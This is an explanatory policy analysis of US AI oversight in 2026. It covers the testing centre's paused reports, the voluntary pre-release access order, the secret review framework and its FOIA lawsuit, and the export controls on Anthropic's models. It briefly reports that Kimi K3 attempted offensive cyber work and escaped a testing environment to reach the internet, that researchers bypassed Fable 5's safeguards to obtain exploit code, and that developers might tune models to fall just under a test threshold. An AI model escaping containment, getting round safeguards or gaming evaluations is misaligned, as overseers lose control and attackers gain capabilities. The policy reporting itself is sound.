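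The two bodies have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and tests, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) quoted their finding that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". Khanna added that in August the same model escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. Neither institute could make Moonshot AI repair the safeguards.

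The British institute is also close to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the government's signals intelligence agency. Transformer judged that the institute had more influence across government than the American centre, partly because it works with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. So a testing body can work closely with a head of government and still publish unwelcome findings.

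### The halt in publication

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

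The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because criminals could learn from a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities which model to use and what to ask of it. The order had also just required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of those abilities. But this argument does not apply to every result. The centre could state that a safeguard had failed without explaining how to defeat it, as software companies often do when they announce a security flaw.

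Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. In response, the White House told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter dated June 26, just over two weeks after the Journal's story. He wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He supported the National Security Agency's role but asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers build on each other's work and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

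The halt was partial. The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, and then the joint test of Kimi K3. It also continued to write guidance. In October the centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). On November 24 the centre asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for instance to make a weapon.

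The Associated Press therefore overstated the case when it reported in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". But none of these documents assessed an American frontier model, the kind the centre sees first under its agreements. The centre's evaluations of Chinese models had also become narrower. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the latest ones no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study that subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

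In his August 13 letter, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt and explain why the centre had removed information about its testing agreements. Transformer reported that this information had disappeared from the department's website in May without explanation. As a member of the minority party, Khanna could request answers by September 1 but could not compel them. The companies whose models the centre had tested were free to describe the results themselves, so the public depended more on their accounts during the halt.

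### Control from the White House

The centre has had little stable leadership in 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. Earlier in the year the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

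Chris Fall replaced Burns and announced the May agreements. He resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the centre's acting director as well. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

White House officials had become involved in running the centre by then. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 12, 2026) summarised a report by The Information, a technology news site. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around when Burns was removed. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

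A White House official said the plan was meant to improve coordination, because problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. The events of the summer partly support this explanation. Treasury, Commerce and several White House offices all had a say in what happened to new models, while the centre, which knew most about the models' abilities, had only a minor part in those discussions. Officials who worked closer to the President's advisers might find it easier to show them test results.

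The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. This account broadly matches The Information's, but it does not establish whether the three officials had moved. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

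Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy. The critics cited no case of the White House changing a finding. They have stronger grounds for concern about publication, because Cairncross had helped to order the pause and would now supervise some of the people whose reports it affected.

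Others saw an advantage in the change, because closeness to President Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Congress sets the centre's regular budget, which limits how much the White House can add. But the White House can ask Congress for more, and the Technology Modernization Fund shows that an agency can sometimes get extra money from within the executive branch. For a centre with $15 million, even a modest sum would pay for more testers and computing power.

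The President did not need *Trump v. Slaughter* to gain this control, because the centre was never an independent agency and Congress has not written its duties into law. No statute protects its director from dismissal or requires it to publish its findings. Under the usual Commerce Department chain of command, instructions would pass from the secretary to the director of NIST and then to the head of the centre, and a congressional committee could question each of them. If the centre took instructions informally from the White House, the committee would first have to find out who had given them.

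## The June 2026 order on voluntary access before release

### Anthropic's Mythos model

In early 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked the Biden order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that countries would win the future of AI "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety". By May 2026 the White House was considering whether to vet powerful new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* traced the change to a new class of models that could find security flaws very quickly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to cause alarm.

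Anthropic announced in April that Mythos could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026) reports that the company had shared the model only with about 50 organisations, which were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms.

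The government had no settled way to deal with such a model. When Anthropic planned to share Mythos with another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve them all. But there was no formal procedure for officials to object or for Anthropic to respond. On June 2, the day Trump signed the order, the company announced that it had added 150 organisations.

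An arrangement with Anthropic alone would not have solved the problem for long. Axios reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's abilities and that Chinese developers were racing to catch up.

### The May debate over mandatory review

In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity, held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Under that plan, developers could still have released models to the public without Pentagon testing.

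Other officials considered going further. One option was a formal government review of all new models, and another was to give the government first access without any power to block a release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). Such vetting would have amounted to a licence. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea. By the time E&E News published *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, the latest draft asked developers to submit certain models to a voluntary review.

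Mandatory testing still had supporters on the right. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Steve Bannon, the President's former chief strategist, and more than 60 other figures in the MAGA movement appealed to the President. Bessent was reportedly among the officials who took the risks seriously and wanted the President to sign the voluntary order. The leading developers were also cooperating, partly because they hoped to avoid harsher measures.

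### The cancelled signing of May 21

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead".

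David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had called him that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary review could become de facto licensing (where companies need government approval in practice, though no law requires it), slow American companies and give China the lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One of its sources attributed the delay mainly to Trump's dislike of regulation.

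These accounts of private conversations rely on anonymous sources, but the argument about China they attribute to Sacks matches the reason Trump gave in public. The draft did not compel developers to do anything, so the argument was about what the order might lead to. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that some opponents objected to the government having any settled role.

### From 90 days to 30

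Trump signed the revised order on June 2 without a ceremony. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared it with the May draft and found that the government's maximum access to a model had fallen from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

The other change added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Under the draft, the agencies would have consulted the director of NIST directly. Under the signed order, they go through the secretary, the director's superior. This gave the secretary, Howard Lutnick, a formal but only consultative role in designing the framework.

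Rosenblat's Just Security article lists the clause saying the order creates no licence requirement as another addition. But the clause was already in the leaked draft that Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* quoted in May. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document.

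The shorter window matters to a developer competing closely with rivals. It also reduces the number of models that testers might need to examine at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. With a 90-day window, all six could have been waiting for review at the same time.

But 30 days may be too short for the people who have to act on the results. Raul Brens noted in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) that the government took roughly two months to coordinate a response to Mythos. He doubted that organisations already struggling to move quickly could prepare in half that time.

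### How the order works

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work.

The process begins with tests that measure only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and others. The White House stressed the order's narrow scope on the day of the signing, in a social media post that read in part "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

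A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so the developer has no right to see the threshold or the reasons for a decision. This makes planning harder because the answer may depend on a test the developer cannot run.

If the developer gives the government access to a covered model, officials must follow rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and permitted uses of the model. These rules protect the public as well as the developer, because someone who stole a dangerous model from a government system could use it to find and exploit flaws before anyone fixed them. The Congressional Research Service warned that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

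The next stage is early access for "trusted partners" chosen jointly by the developer and the government. The order does not define the term, but it states that the purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A bank or an electricity company, for example, could use the model to search its own systems for flaws. A separate provision tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Safa Shahwan Edwards of the Atlantic Council cautioned that many such organisations lack the staff to use these tools and that the order does not seem to provide matching investment in training.

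Under the order, the 30-day period ends on the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often described it as the period before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so public release could come much more than 30 days after the government first sees the model.

The order also sets no standard for deciding when a covered model is safe enough to release, which is the central decision in any licensing system. It does not specify what should happen if testers find a serious danger. The government can tell the developer what it found and help partners prepare, but section 3 gives it no power to delay the release.

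Section 3(c), which disclaims a licence requirement, applies only to "this section" and does not forbid agencies to use other laws. Section 5(a) preserves the powers they already have. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls this a stark contradiction of the order. The action was at odds with the order's emphasis on voluntary cooperation, but the wording did not prohibit it.

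### What a developer loses by declining

A developer that declines breaks no law, but it loses the chance to learn officially whether its model is covered, to have government specialists look for dangers its own staff may have missed, and to get official help choosing which defenders should have the model first. But it keeps control of its release date and avoids questions about the model's design, training data and red-team results, which the Congressional Research Service expects could be probing.

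The larger consequences of staying out are indirect. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warns that developers who stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation, so participation may be close to mandatory in practice. A bank choosing between two similar models might well prefer the one the government has examined.

The export controls on Anthropic made these risks easier to imagine. The Center for American Progress describes the controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. A developer reading the order on June 2 could have concluded that refusing to give access before release would have few consequences. Two weeks later, it would also have had to consider what the government might do under other laws.

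### The case for voluntary access

Binding rules would have to come from Congress, as NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted, but an order creating a voluntary framework could at least get agencies and companies working together within weeks. Writing after the cancelled ceremony, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, a White House under intense pressure would probably overreact if a public model began to find and exploit unknown flaws on a large scale.

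The design also puts cyber specialists in charge of the tests. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser now at the Atlantic Council, thought developers would benefit from clearer expectations. Anthropic had to create its own procedure for Mythos, including deciding which organisations should receive it. She also expected the government to gain time to protect its own systems.

Supporters of the signed version also cited competition with China, the argument that had nearly stopped the order. Kit Conklin, also of the Atlantic Council, wrote that the government has to protect national security without slowing American companies with "bureaucratic red tape". He considered a voluntary framework with classified tests far better than a broad licensing requirement, which might let China catch up.

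This argument is stronger against a licensing process of uncertain length than against a 30-day review. Anthropic had already chosen to withhold Mythos from the public for more than 30 days. Will LaRivee, another of the Atlantic Council's contributors, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI already ran their own tests of dangerous abilities, so the order arguably formalised existing work. If he is right, the order should be a small burden on those companies, but it may also do little to change their behaviour.

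Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

### Rosenblat's case for a mandatory version

Rosenblat, who works at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, thinks the order built most of what a mandatory system would need but failed to use it. She accepts that a comparison with medicines is imperfect. Scientists can test a drug with a known formula, whereas how an AI model behaves depends on how people adapt it, what they ask and which other systems it can reach. Researchers also do not agree on how to measure the danger of many possible harms.

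Rosenblat considers cybersecurity an exception because a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't, so the result is fairly objective. It is much harder to agree on whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. She therefore thinks the classified tests remove the main technical objection to mandatory review for cybersecurity, and that the remaining obstacle is political.

Her main complaint is that a voluntary system cannot bind the developers who most need oversight. Companies that cooperate now could change their minds, and a reckless company, or one controlled by a foreign adversary, may never take part. DeBlanc-Knowles was similarly concerned that a developer might rush a model to market to avoid waiting for a federal process.

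One reply is that Rosenblat's tests can show that a model is good at finding software flaws, but this ability helps both attackers and the people repairing the software. A licensing agency would still have to decide whether safeguards were strong enough, how many defenders needed a head start and for how long. Those decisions depend on how much risk is acceptable, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. A rule that required only access, with no power to refuse a release, would avoid much of this difficulty.

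American law would also have limited reach over a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights online, but that does not explain why an American company should be free to refuse access before release. The better defence of the signed order is that Rosenblat's proposal needed legislation that did not exist in June 2026. Matthew Ferren took a middle position in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, calling the order a good start that needed to be followed by more robust policy.

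### Objections to official discretion

Other critics worried that the order gave officials too much freedom. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "a step in the right direction" in the Associated Press's report on the signing, but warned that the government could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from the free-market think tank CEI, supported the rejection of licensing but expressed unease about the government's role in selecting trusted partners.

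Being able to leave a voluntary programme protects a company from unfair treatment by officials only if refusing to take part is safe, which became doubtful after the export controls. It does not help a company that loses early access because officials left it off the list of trusted partners, since that company was never in the programme.

Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council saw an accountability gap in the classified tests, because Congress, state governments and hospitals would have to act on assessments they could not verify. Jen Roberts, also of the Atlantic Council, expected the tests to give the United States an intelligence advantage, because officials would learn before each model's public release what it could do in an attack. That would benefit national security, but it would also give the government an interest in the models beyond making them safe. For example, an agency that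 gathers foreign intelligence may sometimes prefer not to disclose an ability it could use.

Critics also objected to how the order divided work among agencies. The Commerce Department's centre had signed new testing agreements with three developers only four weeks earlier, and its remit included cybersecurity. DeBlanc-Knowles feared that companies would not know which agency to approach about what. Her colleague Sara Ann Brackett made a similar complaint about the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, because the existing national database already had overlapping managers, too little money and a large backlog.

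### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not describe the framework's contents. The order required the tests, but not the framework, to be classified, so many people had expected to read it. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

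The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on these meetings, who spoke to reporters anonymously.

Sources told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026). It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Several officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review. Companies also heard that they should submit versions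 close to the one they planned to release, which would make the results more relevant but leave less time to fix a serious problem.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Once a developer publishes the weights, neither it nor the government can take them back, so a check before release would be especially useful for these models. But a system of trusted partners and controlled access would be hard to apply to them, and strict rules could burden developers who share their work freely. The administration had not decided whether to include open models, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told the companies they were considering it.

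Secrecy gave an advantage to the companies involved in the discussions. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that other firms would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. A smaller developer could find out late that its next model was covered, while a larger rival had already planned for the review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the document, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

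### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records. It sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's argument that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

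The government soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal basis for the programme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides.

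The refusal came in a letter of October 30, which covered 30 records with a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the index that came with it:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations and legal advice |
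| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law and confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the remark described only part of the document or officials classified the document later.

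The government cited the May 24 draft order as the record covering the programme's legal authority. Allen argues that no such authority exists. A truly voluntary programme needs very little, because officials can ask companies for help and companies can agree. Legal authority matters more if officials have the final say over who receives a model. The index describes the messages as identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access", which suggests official approval, although the names came from the companies' own customer lists. The first message predates the finished framework by more than five weeks, so officials were clearing partners before they had completed the rules.

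### Security and outside checks

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the framework private. In October the government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for some of the information. A developer that knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it. Criminals who knew who the trusted partners were could try to steal an unreleased model from them.

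These reasons for secrecy are weaker for the basic rules. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, agrees that the government should withhold details that would help attackers, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. The government could also publish the procedure for choosing partners without naming them.

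Without seeing the basic rules, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying them consistently. If attackers used a model soon after its review, the public would not know whether testers had missed the danger, reported it to a developer that ignored them, or never looked for it. The Center for American Progress says officials could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, though it offers no evidence that this has happened.

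A judge could still order the government to release some of the records, although Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings and do not depend on the Freedom of Information Act. Several senators had already written to the administration to ask what the framework contained.

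## Export controls and government-approved access in summer 2026

### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary access. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix security flaws. The administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac.

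Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an account of the dispute by the law firm Spencer Fane.

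The restriction allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, and Lutnick had threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone. With months of warning, it might have been able to build identity checks, but business customers would still have had to sort their employees by nationality. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, including some the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

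On June 26, Lutnick allowed listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. By the company's measurements, it stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

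Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for official tests. Some of this continued existing work, but in his June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick listed the company's commitment to cooperate on standards and releases among his reasons for easing the controls. Anthropic therefore negotiated its "voluntary" cooperation while the government kept the company's main new product off the market.

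### Remote use as an export

Under US export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. This is known as a deemed export. For example, a firm that shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in Texas may need the same licence it would need to send the design to China. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

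The Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the bureau has often used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, restricting access for all foreign nationals worldwide.

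Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is the bureau's regulations, which let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

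It is even less clear that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. A model's weights are the clearest example of a technology that export law can control, and an employee who receives them has probably received an export. But a customer only sends prompts and receives answers over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

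The government could argue that remote access lets foreign laboratories copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

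*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggested a different argument, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop something the regulations cover, such as software for cyberattacks. This might apply to a working exploit, but not to most chatbot answers. Moreover, Lutnick had restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

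Rozenshtein, writing on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the department's authority was at least plausible. The Harvard essay, written after the letter was public, called the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". A published rule on weights would have had a firmer legal basis, but the administration had dropped the Biden-era version in May 2025 because it thought the rule would stifle innovation. Mayer Brown suggested a temporary entry on the bureau's control list, from which every developer could learn which technical thresholds concerned the government.

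### Notice, reasons and review

Lutnick gave a legal reason for the controls but almost no facts to support it. He wrote that officials saw a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could obtain the models, according to a copy of the letter described in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain how they might obtain the models or what they might use them for. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, the company complained of receiving only spoken evidence of a possible bypass.

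On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether other models had the same abilities, what would justify lifting the controls and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress requires for identifying emerging technologies to control. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

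Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued. The legal technology company had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported its claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

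Congress exempted most export decisions from the usual court review of an agency's reasoning, but courts can still hear claims that an agency acted wholly outside its statute. These claims are hard to win, because a judge must uphold a decision that the statute allows, even if the judge thinks it was unwise or badly explained.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to vacate. Courts sometimes still hear such cases if the government could easily repeat what it did. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change". Even a fast lawsuit would have been unlikely to produce a final ruling within the 18 days the controls lasted.

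### The security case for acting within hours

The government feared that anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards could use the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a social media post on June 13. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a bypass that could make Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort when it refused.

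If officials believed this, they had good reason to hurry. Writing an ordinary regulation takes months, and publishing the details of an unfixed bypass could have helped attackers use it. Amazon was also a credible source because, as an investor in Anthropic, it had little to gain from exaggerating a problem with the company's newest product.

Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. It reviewed Amazon's report and found that less capable models could identify the same software flaws. It also tested eight other models on the one exploit in the report, and all eight could reproduce it, including its own smaller model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to hinder attackers.

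Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders supported it too. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The testing centre's view of the safeguards, as Anthropic reported it, also fits the company's account better than Sacks's. The government published no technical evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it knew of something worse.

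Even if the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks claimed, export controls were poorly suited to the problem. They restricted only foreign access, so in theory an American criminal could have kept using the bypass. The order prevented this only because Anthropic could not separate its American users from its foreign ones.

The two sides also had not agreed on how to measure the severity of a bypass. Anthropic thinks perfect safeguards are currently impossible, so it warned that treating any bypass as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It proposed scoring each bypass technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Officials who disagreed with the company's scores would then have had to explain which part of the danger they thought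 it had underestimated.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Many observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and officials reportedly had no plans to apply them to models with similar abilities. Lee (2026) pointed out in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the next major release would help show whether this was a policy for one company or the whole industry.

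On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of models led by GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. At officials' request, it first released the models to a small group of trusted partners instead of launching them openly as planned. Altman introduced the limited release on social media as "Bad news".

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the choice of partners. In Fortune, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers first needed government clearance. The Associated Press also described the customers as approved, in a story that Broadband Breakfast republished as *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). OpenAI itself said, more mildly, that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from sending officials a list to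 waiting for their permission.

On July 8, twelve days after the announcement, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The company did not want such government involvement to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

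The restriction on GPT-5.6 weakens the theory that the government was concerned only with Anthropic, but it does not show that officials treated the two companies equally. OpenAI received a request before its launch and could negotiate the terms, whereas Anthropic received an order after its launch, backed by criminal penalties. OpenAI also had to consider that order when deciding how to respond, so its agreement is weak evidence that the request was voluntary.

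### What Gold Eagle did

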